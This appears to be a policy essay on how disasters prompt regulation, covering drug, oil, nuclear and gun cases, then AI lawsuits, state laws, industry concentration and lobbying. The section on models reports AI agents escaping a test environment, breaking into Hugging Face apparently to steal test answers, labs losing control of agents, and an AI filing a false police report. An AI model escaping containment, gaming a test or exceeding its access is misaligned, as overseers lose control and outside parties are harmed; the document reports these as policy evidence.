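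FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* credits journalists and consumer groups with getting a reluctant Congress to take up a new law years earlier. But the bill still pending in 1937 did not require companies to test drugs before selling them. Henry Wallace, the agriculture secretary, whose department then included the FDA, told Congress that a few cheap animal tests would have exposed the poison. Victims' mothers wrote to President Roosevelt and women's organizations rallied for a strong law, according to the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug was safe.

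Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note that scholars now routinely attribute new regulation to crises like this one. They discuss this "tragedy narrative" as an alternative to capture theory, because in it outraged voters produce the rules, not the industry. The 1938 law fits the narrative only partly. The deaths explain the safety requirement and probably the timing, but most of the law came out of the five-year struggle described in *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*. The industry also got some of what it wanted. The Federal Trade Commission, which companies preferred, gained control of most drug advertising, and a new drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

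Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. Senator Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and in June 1962 senators friendly to the industry had removed much of his bill in a closed meeting. On July 15 the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's role in blocking thalidomide. The Senate passed a stronger bill by 78 to 0 in August, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10.

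The 1962 drug law's main new requirement was that companies prove their drugs work. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and the 1938 law had already given Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, the power to block it. Congress responded to a safety disaster with an effectiveness rule because the bill already before it contained one. Senator Kefauver's proposal to make companies license their patents to competitors, which would have reduced profits the most, still failed.

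The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska similarly ended what Birkland calls a fourteen-year logjam in Congress. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required double hulls on tankers and let states keep stricter liability laws, against the industry's wishes.

### Leaded gasoline in 1924 and Deepwater Horizon in 2010

In October 1924, five workers died after making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. About ten more died at other plants around that time. New York City and several other places banned leaded gasoline, and in May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales while the surgeon general appointed a committee of experts. The committee studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, for a few months. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline if companies handled it properly. It also recommended longer studies, which the government never paid for.

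Ethyl lost about a year of sales by pausing, but the pause probably saved its business. Congress had no bill pending, and no federal agency had clear authority over gasoline. The deaths had also exposed a danger inside factories, which the companies could reduce with better equipment. The danger to everyone else developed more slowly and was much harder to see. So the industry could fix the problem that had made the news and keep selling the product until the fights of the 1970s and 1980s.

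In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. The well released more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. The House passed a bill in July to tighten safety rules and remove a cap on companies' liability, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress later directed most of BP's water-pollution fines to the Gulf states, but the money paid for restoration and did not improve rig safety.

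The usual explanation is not enough here, because there was a proposal and enormous publicity. Alaska's spill came from a tanker, and stricter hull rules threatened few jobs elsewhere, but limits on deepwater drilling threatened jobs in the states the oil had polluted. When the Obama administration suspended deepwater drilling until October, Senator Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, blocked the confirmation of the president's budget director in protest. The administration did reorganize the drilling regulator and issue new safety rules, but the next administration was able to relax rules in 2019 without asking Congress.

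### Why countries disagreed about nuclear accidents

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 released little radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing reactors for about a year and tightened its rules, but Congress passed no law to restrict nuclear power. Birkland attributes the limited results to the accident's intangible effects and to politics that were already highly polarized. Rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity had already stopped orders for new reactors in the United States, though people often say the accident ended construction there. France kept building reactors after the accident. Sweden held a referendum in 1980 because of it and decided to close its reactors by 2010, but later reversed that decision.

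The Fukushima accident of March 2011 makes a cleaner comparison, because every government learned of it at the same time.

| Country | Response |
|---|---|
| Germany | Shut eight of its 17 reactors that year and the last in 2023 |
| Italy | Voted 94% to 6% in June 2011 against reviving nuclear power |
| Japan | Had every reactor offline by May 2012, ran two from July 2012 to September 2013, then began restarts under new safety rules in 2015 |
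| China | Paused approvals, then resumed them in 2012 |
| United States | Licensed two new reactors in February 2012 |

Germany had an anti-nuclear party in parliament and had passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government had weakened that law only months before the Fukushima accident, and an important state election was 16 days away when the accident happened. Chinese officials faced no such election. The distant accident seems to have given German opponents of nuclear power a majority they had nearly reached already, and to have helped opponents elsewhere much less.

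The German case also shows that a government can beat a concentrated industry and still have reason to regret the result. The utilities lost their reactors and later received about €2.4 billion in compensation. Economists who studied the phase-out found that coal plants ran more and that the extra air pollution probably killed hundreds of people a year.

### Studies that count the failures

Researchers who study only the disasters that led to laws miss the ones that led to none, so they need to start with the events. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin did this for guns in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). They compared American states over 25 years and found that a mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills the following year. But in states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions rose by about 75%. They found no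 significant effect on the laws that Democratic legislatures passed.

Mass shootings clearly put guns on the agenda, and the party in power then decided what to do about them. Guns probably aren't typical of other products, because gun politics is unusually partisan and gun owners are a large, organized group as well as customers. Still, the case is good evidence that attention doesn't necessarily lead to restraint.

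Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg (2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with the Olympics or other major news. Few industries oppose disaster relief, and sending it is far easier than passing a law. If competing news can affect relief decisions, it could easily affect a bill that needs months of attention.

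### Chatbot deaths and the laws that followed

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. Three months later a California state senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the companion chatbot bill seven weeks later.

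The law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human when users might be misled, to follow a protocol when users express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users known to be minors to take a break every three hours. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, opposed by the technology industry, that would have kept many chatbots away from children unless companies could rule out certain harms. He said the bill might amount to a ban on minors using the chatbots. As in 1962, the deaths helped pass a bill that was already prepared, but the measures the industry most disliked did not become law.

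Connecticut passed a broader law in May 2026. It covers AI companions and protects whistleblowers at companies developing frontier models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Whistleblowers could reveal a hidden danger, as tobacco documents did, but the law doesn't stop a company from training a model.

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026, accusing it of encouraging suicides and aiding mass shooters (Semafor, *Florida sues OpenAI over safety concerns*, 2026). Eight more states sued on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made false claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also say that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and collected children's data without proper consent.

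The eight states suing OpenAI are using a method that worked against Meta. They argue that OpenAI sold a dangerous product and lied about it, which fits more easily into consumer protection law than a claim that a chatbot is defective. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million and a judge later added $567 million, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2026, Meta also agreed to a settlement with nearly every state that could cost it $18 billion.

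OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it released in August. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of those protections did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI also said it wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". Meta had made a similar appeal after settling, and a company that has to pay for safeguards has good reason to want its competitors to pay for them too.

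Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that all the attorneys general in the October suits except Arizona's are Republicans. Harm to children can therefore bring in politicians who might not support general limits on AI. But only eight states joined the suits, while 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023.

### From chatbots to the models behind them

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking, which state attorneys general complained about in a letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), the model's agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the test answers. OpenAI said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

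No one died, but the incident gave states a reason to object to how OpenAI develops models as well as to what it sells. Several plaintiffs have since asked courts for limits on that work:

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Limit requested |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | June (request added in September) | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight |
| LASST, a legal nonprofit | September | No access by OpenAI's agents to other people's computers without permission |
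| Eight states | October | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits | November | No further development of the most advanced models by five companies |
| California | November | An end to unsafe testing, through an injunction and abatement of a public nuisance |

As part of its suit over harm to children, Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models (Reuters, *Florida asks court to bar OpenAI from developing new models*, 2026). The state also wants minors kept off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). One of these demands may succeed without the other. A judge can order a company to check ages or stop making a false claim, and can tell whether it has obeyed. A requirement that models be "aligned with human values" is much harder to enforce. OpenAI could also settle the children's claims with money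 and product changes, as Meta did, if the states were willing to drop their demands about development.

California would find that trade harder to make, because its suit is about development itself. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has not yet presented its case at trial, but if the state proves these claims, a court could order specific safeguards for tests without defining alignment. That would restrain how OpenAI develops advanced models, though it might not stop any of them.

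The nonprofits' suit names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists later incidents at more than one lab, including one in which an AI model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. A series of incidents could keep the subject in the news for longer than a single accident would. But a court may hesitate to stop research at five companies when Congress has not done so.

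Members of Congress reacted quickly. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill to set security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Unlike Kefauver's bill, neither had years of hearings behind it.

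At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said AI companies should pay for the damage their systems cause. Hawley said Sam Altman had declined to appear. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. Less than five months after the hack, it is too early to say that Congress will do nothing, since the 1938 law took eight months. So far, deaths linked to chatbots have led to rules for chatbots, but limits on advanced models have been requested and not adopted.

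### Waiting for a warning

Some people who want stricter AI rules hope for a "warning shot", a disaster bad enough to alarm the public but small enough to recover from. The idea is reasonable, because the possible victims of a future AI disaster are as diffuse an interest as there could be, and arguments about unseen risks rarely move voters. A limited disaster would show voters the danger. Theo Bearman, a policy researcher quoted by Common Dreams, called the July hack a "quintessential warning shot" and asked what more evidence people needed.

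A problem with the idea of a warning shot is that people can always decide that an event was not the warning, or that it proves something else. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the Hugging Face hack was new, which means earlier evidence of the same danger had attracted much less attention. The week after OpenAI's disclosure, Altman was in Washington pressing for the company's latest model to be released quickly, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The hack could also make some governments want stronger AI sooner, to defend against other people's AI.

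A company can relieve some of the pressure on it by stopping voluntarily, as Ethyl did in 1925. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This may well have been responsible, but it left OpenAI to decide when the work was safe to resume, whereas a licensing law would not leave that decision to the company.

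The most serious objection is that the first large AI disaster might be impossible to recover from. Drug regulators could learn from the sulfanilamide disaster because Massengill's product stopped killing people once inspectors had collected the bottles. An AI system that copied itself onto thousands of computers might be much harder to remove.

If there is a 60% chance that a recoverable disaster comes before any irreversible one, and a 40% chance that it then leads to effective limits in time, relying on such a warning works only 24% of the time, and the disaster still hurts people. The 60% depends mostly on the technology and on luck. Campaigners can raise the 40% by getting a bill drafted, debated and ready to pass before a disaster happens. If they find enough votes along the way, the bill can pass without one.

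## Who gains from advanced AI, and how concentrated the gains are

How legislators vote on a bill to limit AI will depend partly on who would lose from the bill and how much. The largest profits from AI currently go to a few companies that design and make chips, while more than a billion people use AI. Three other groups fall between the chipmakers and the users: hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centers and rent out computing), frontier labs that train the most capable models, and thousands of firms that build products on those models.

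### From chips to users

In the three months to October 25, 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and made a profit of $65.3 billion. By late 2025, its chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia designs chips but does not make them. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Three companies make most of the special memory the chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

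TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported. The ten largest contract chipmakers took in $53.5 billion that quarter, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

Much of Nvidia's revenue also comes from a few large customers. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data center products it sold last quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It is hard to tell how much of these companies' profit comes from AI, because they use the same chips to serve cloud customers, train their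 own models and choose which ads people see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* suggests that systems that choose ads and content are probably very lucrative for Google and Meta.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put their combined revenue at $100 billion a year by July. That is about $25 billion a quarter, well under half of Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, and much of it goes to their suppliers. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

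Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. It also estimated that businesses spent $19 billion that year on products built on the models.

| | Leading firms | Revenue, profit or spending | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by Google | Nvidia's profit: $65.3 billion a quarter | Nvidia: over 66% of AI computing capacity |
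| Chipmaking | TSMC | Ten largest firms' revenue: $53.5 billion a quarter | TSMC: 72.5% of contract chipmaking |
| Data centers | Five hyperscalers | Hyperscalers' purchases from Nvidia: $60.1 billion a quarter | Five firms: 71% of AI computing power |
| Frontier labs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others | OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue: about $25 billion a quarter | Three firms: 88% of business spending on models (2025) |
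| Products built on models | Thousands of firms | Business spending: $19 billion (all of 2025) | No comparable figure |

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Five equal firms score 2,000 and twenty equal firms score 500. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. In the earlier example of a $100 million campaign, each of five equal firms would have paid for the whole campaign, but none of twenty would.

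For contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, the three largest firms contribute:

- TSMC: 72.5² = 5,256
- Samsung: 5.9² = 35
- SMIC: 5.4² = 29

The other firms share the remaining 16.2%. None is larger than SMIC, so together they add less than 90 points to the index. The total is therefore between 5,320 and about 5,410, roughly the score of a market with two equal firms.

These shares also include chips for phones and cars, and production of AI chips alone is more concentrated. Huawei, which uses a separate supply chain because of US export controls, had roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. If a single manufacturer made all of Huawei's chips and TSMC made all the other AI chips, the index would be about 8,900, compared with at least 2,770 for the labs based on Menlo's figures.

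A high score does not necessarily mean that a firm would fight restraint. TSMC could use some of its factories for phone chips if demand for AI fell, though it would probably earn less. The index also treats firms as separate even when one partly owns another. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring, and Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic. A rule that reduces the labs' profits would also hurt these hyperscalers, because they own shares in the labs and rent computing capacity to them.

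### How much of the benefit the sellers keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations. He studied American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001 and estimated how much of the gain from better technology went to unusually high profits rather than lower prices. Innovators initially kept about 7% of the gain, and competition then reduced that share by about 20% a year.

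Suppose an invention saves people $100 million every year, and its inventor keeps $7 million in the first year and 20% less each year after. At a discount rate of 9% a year, the savings are worth about $1.2 billion today and the inventor's profits about $26 million, or 2.2% of the total.

The estimate is an average over all kinds of innovation, including those that anyone could copy immediately. A company with a strong patent, or the only factory that can make a chip, may keep much more than 2%.

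Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated the consumer surplus from generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. They asked Americans whether they would give up their AI tools for a month in return for a payment, and varied the amount. The average user wanted $98. With about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion that the main companies earned from generative AI in the United States. Stanford's 2026 AI Index raised the estimate to $172 billion a year.

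These totals may be too high as a measure of consumer surplus, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. They also leave out harms to people other than the users, such as a student whose classmates make fake nude pictures of her. But they omit what businesses gain too, some of which reaches customers through lower prices.

Nvidia's profit last quarter was more than a third of Stanford's estimate of the benefit for a whole year, so its share appears to be well above 2%. But much of the money came from companies that are building data centers for customers they expect to have later. If those customers don't arrive, Nvidia will have profited from its buyers' mistake, but if they do, the eventual benefit to users could be large enough that Nvidia's share of it is small.

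### Falling prices and open-weight models

The frontier labs have trouble keeping their share of the gains because any given level of AI quickly becomes cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

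Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given test score, by about 66% a quarter, and the decline slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Prices may also have fallen partly because investors were covering the labs' losses. Test scores are also only a rough substitute for useful work. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year.

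Some of the competition comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. A lab cannot charge much for an ability that customers can get for the cost of electricity and a graphics card. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models.

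The leading labs also compete closely with each other. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other in ratings based on people choosing between pairs of answers, according to Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). A 22-point gap means people should prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models, was 79 points behind, so people should still prefer its answer to the leader's about 39% of the time.

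These ratings probably understate the leaders' advantage, since most people's questions are too easy to reveal differences between the best models. Stanford HAI reports that the gap between open and closed models widened again in 2025. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the frontier labs less than they seem to, because the labs are also making their models cheaper to run. A business may prefer a slightly more expensive model that needs no technical staff.

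AI labs can earn far more in total even as the price of each answer falls, if customers ask for enough additional work. But most of their ability to charge a premium comes from having newer models than their competitors. This gives them a strong interest in being allowed to release the next model, even if nobody restricts the current one.

### Who owns the companies

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left its nonprofit foundation with about 26% of the company. Employees and investors other than Microsoft held about 47%, though later fundraising has changed these percentages. Also in October 2025, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of their stock. An engineer with several million dollars in shares has a much larger stake in the company's growth than most of its customers, and may also know more about the technology's dangers.

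Venture funds invest in the labs partly on behalf of pension funds and university endowments, and usually keep about a fifth of the profit. Many households also own part of the industry through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list. In late 2025 Nvidia made up between 7% and 8% of the S&P 500, so a family with $50,000 in an S&P 500 fund had about $3,750 in Nvidia. A rule that reduced Nvidia's value by 10% would have cost the family about $375, an amount the whole fund often gains or loses in a day.

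In 2022, 58% of American families owned some stock, according to the Federal Reserve, but the richest tenth of households hold nearly nine-tenths of the total value. An industry could truthfully advertise that a rule would hurt ordinary people's retirement savings, even though most of the loss would fall on people who are already rich.

Control can be much more concentrated than ownership. Anthropic's IPO filing of October 26, 2026 gives public shareholders almost no control, Fortune reported. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a single share through a joint company, and that share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

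Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing this vote. The founders lose control only if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

Anthropic's structure weakens the link Olson assumed between a firm's losses and its lobbying, because the people who control the company may care about something besides the share price. They could accept a safety rule that most shareholders would vote against, or oppose one that shareholders would welcome. But the company still has to pay for computing and keep up with competitors.

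### Labor's share of income

Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), in the International Business Times, reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half.

AI can explain only part of the decline in labor's share of income. The share was about 58% in 1970, and most of the fall came before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Economists have blamed earlier automation, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies with few employees. They disagree about how much each contributed, and there is no reliable estimate of AI's contribution.

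AI can also lower labor's share of income by raising profits, even if it replaces no workers. Nvidia's operating profit was $41.5 billion higher last quarter than a year earlier, or $166 billion at an annual rate. US income is roughly $33 trillion a year. If all of Nvidia's extra profit counted as American income, it would lower labor's share by about a quarter of a percentage point. This probably overstates the effect, because multinational companies often earn part of their profit abroad.

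The evidence of job losses is weaker. Federal Reserve researchers found this year that AI's effects on the labor market were still small and mixed. A campaign for restraint could accurately say that workers are getting a record low share of income while AI companies earn record profits, but these two facts do not show that AI reduced workers' share.

### Limits on new models and limits on existing ones

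Suppose a user would want $98 a month to give up her chatbot, and the next model would be worth another $10 a month to her. A law banning chatbots would cost her $1,176 a year, almost six times what each household had at stake in the earlier lobbying example, while a three-month delay to the next model would cost her $30 once. She might never hear about the delay, and she would not know what the model could have done for her.

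If 100 million people were in her position, the delay would cost them $3 billion in total. The loss could be much larger if the next model helped to cure a disease, but the future patients would be as hard to organize as the future victims of a dangerous model.

People do complain when they lose something they already use. In August 2025, OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to it and objected, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Their objections delayed the model's retirement by only about six months. OpenAI retired it in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

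Firms that build on the models would also suffer more from losing an existing model than from waiting for a new one. A company whose software depends on Claude might need months to test a replacement. A pause in frontier development could help the company by giving it time to finish a product before the labs offered the same feature. Many of these firms would worry more about a ban on open-weight models than about a pause, because open-weight models give them an alternative if a lab raises its prices.

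A freeze on everyone at the frontier would let followers catch up, and the leading labs would lose their premium. They would also save much of what they now spend on training, so their profits might not fall right away, but their shares could still lose a great deal of value.

It is less clear how much the chip companies would lose from a limit on frontier training. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows how much their frontier labs use. Even so, a good deal of AI computing seems to go to advertising, customer service and other work that such a limit would not affect.

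Nvidia still depends on continued growth. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If a new rule caused the labs to cancel orders, Nvidia could have far more chips and components than it could sell at current prices. A rule with a long notice period would cost it less, because it could stop adding to these commitments before the rule took effect.

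### When users join the fight

*Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) argues that some technology companies also draw political strength from the millions of consumers who rely on them every day and tend to side with them, usually without organizing. A politician who threatens such a service risks annoying millions of people at once. The company can also reach these consumers through its product, without buying advertisements or recruiting members as an ordinary campaign would.

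Uber used this advantage in New York in July 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth of car services. The company added a "de Blasio" option to its app, which showed riders long waits or no cars and helped them email the mayor and city council. The city dropped the plan within about a week. Uber had also bought television advertisements and lobbied officials, so the emails may not have been the only reason.

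In 2018 the city council passed a cap anyway. By then drivers had organized, and several had killed themselves after their earnings fell, so the issue was no longer only about convenient rides. This fits Culpepper and Thelen's prediction that a platform will lose support when an event makes people think about it as citizens instead of as customers.

TikTok's campaign failed much faster. In March 2024, the House was considering a bill that would ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. TikTok showed users a message urging them to call Congress, and the calls overwhelmed many offices. A House committee approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to 0. Some members said the calls had confirmed their fear that a foreign company could use the app to influence Americans.

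The bill became law in April, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. But TikTok was offline for less than a day before President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement. He kept delaying it until a group of mostly American investors took control of the US business a year later. The users' calls did not stop the law, but the app's popularity probably made politicians reluctant to carry out the ban. The law also gave them a way to change the owner without taking the app away from users.

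A chatbot company could organize its users more easily than Uber did, because the chatbot could explain the bill and write each person's letter. But many people already worry about AI's power to persuade, and a chatbot that lobbied its users could confirm that worry, as TikTok's message confirmed worries about TikTok. Users can also switch to another chatbot more easily than they could find another TikTok, so they have less reason to defend a particular company.

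Users of AI do not necessarily oppose restraint. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. People give up nothing by answering a survey, and some of these respondents might object if a rule took away a tool they used at work. Still, it would be hard to persuade most of them that a safety test for an unreleased model threatened the chatbot they already use.

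The size of the profits supports the view that a few companies can fund the opposition by themselves. At last quarter's rate, Nvidia earns $100 million in less than four hours. The consumer surplus estimates support the other view, that AI's benefits are so widely shared that users would resist restraint. Both views could be true of limits on existing products, and politicians would then face opposition from both the companies and their customers.

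Limits on new frontier models look more like the refrigerant ban with a cheap substitute, in which the sellers lost billions and their customers barely noticed. AI companies would have plenty of money to fight such limits but much less help from users, especially if every current model stayed on sale. They would have more success if they convinced people that the limits would raise prices, or that a Chinese competitor would soon offer something better. Users might also care more about unreleased models if the labs announced them early and let businesses plan around them.

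## The AI industry's political record, 2023 to 2026

Olson's theory implies that AI companies will usually block limits on new models, because a few very rich firms would bear most of the cost and most of their customers would hardly notice the limits. Congress has so far passed no such limits, although OpenAI's Sam Altman asked it to create a licensing agency in 2023.

That fits the theory, but it might have happened anyway, since Congress passes few laws on any subject. Two other contests are harder to explain that way. Several state legislatures were ready to pass AI safety laws, so the companies had to stop them. The companies also wanted Congress to pre-empt state laws, which meant persuading it to pass a new law.

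| Proposal | Main supporters | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | AI safety groups, Elon Musk, the actors' union | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Governor vetoed it |
| SB 53, California (2025) | AI safety groups, Anthropic | Technology trade groups, Andreessen Horowitz | Became law |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | AI safety groups | Technology trade groups, Andreessen Horowitz | Became law in a weaker form |
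| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic, state attorneys general, child safety groups | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive order against state AI laws (2025) | White House, technology investors | Privacy and consumer groups | President signed it |
| Three-year freeze on state laws, with audits of labs (2026) | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Unions, consumer advocates, other House Democrats | Congress has not passed it |

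### California and New York

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. To win support, the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, dropped a proposed new agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Both houses passed the bill comfortably in August 2024 despite opposition from AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, saying it was too broad and might stifle innovation (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

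Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut a model down. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount that OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about every five minutes by July 2026. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

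New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. Alex Bores, a state legislator and former engineer at the software company Palantir, co-wrote the bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with rules like California's. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the largest fine to $3 million.

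Both laws let a company release any model it likes if it publishes a safety plan, follows it and reports accidents, so neither is really a restraint. New York took out the main provision that could have stopped a release. Counting this record as one win and two defeats for the industry would therefore be misleading.

Lobbying may not be the only reason for the changes. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their report emphasized transparency. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after President Trump threatened to punish states for strict AI laws. Still, the changes went in the direction the companies wanted, and a mild bill is the kind of compromise Peltzman's model predicts.

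### The campaign to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged the Senate to keep the provision. Dario Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*, and 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

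The idea was less unpopular than the margin suggests. Days earlier, two Republican senators had agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety. When that deal collapsed, even Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban, voted to remove it.

Republicans tried again that November to pass similar language, hoping to attach it to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress left it out of the bill.

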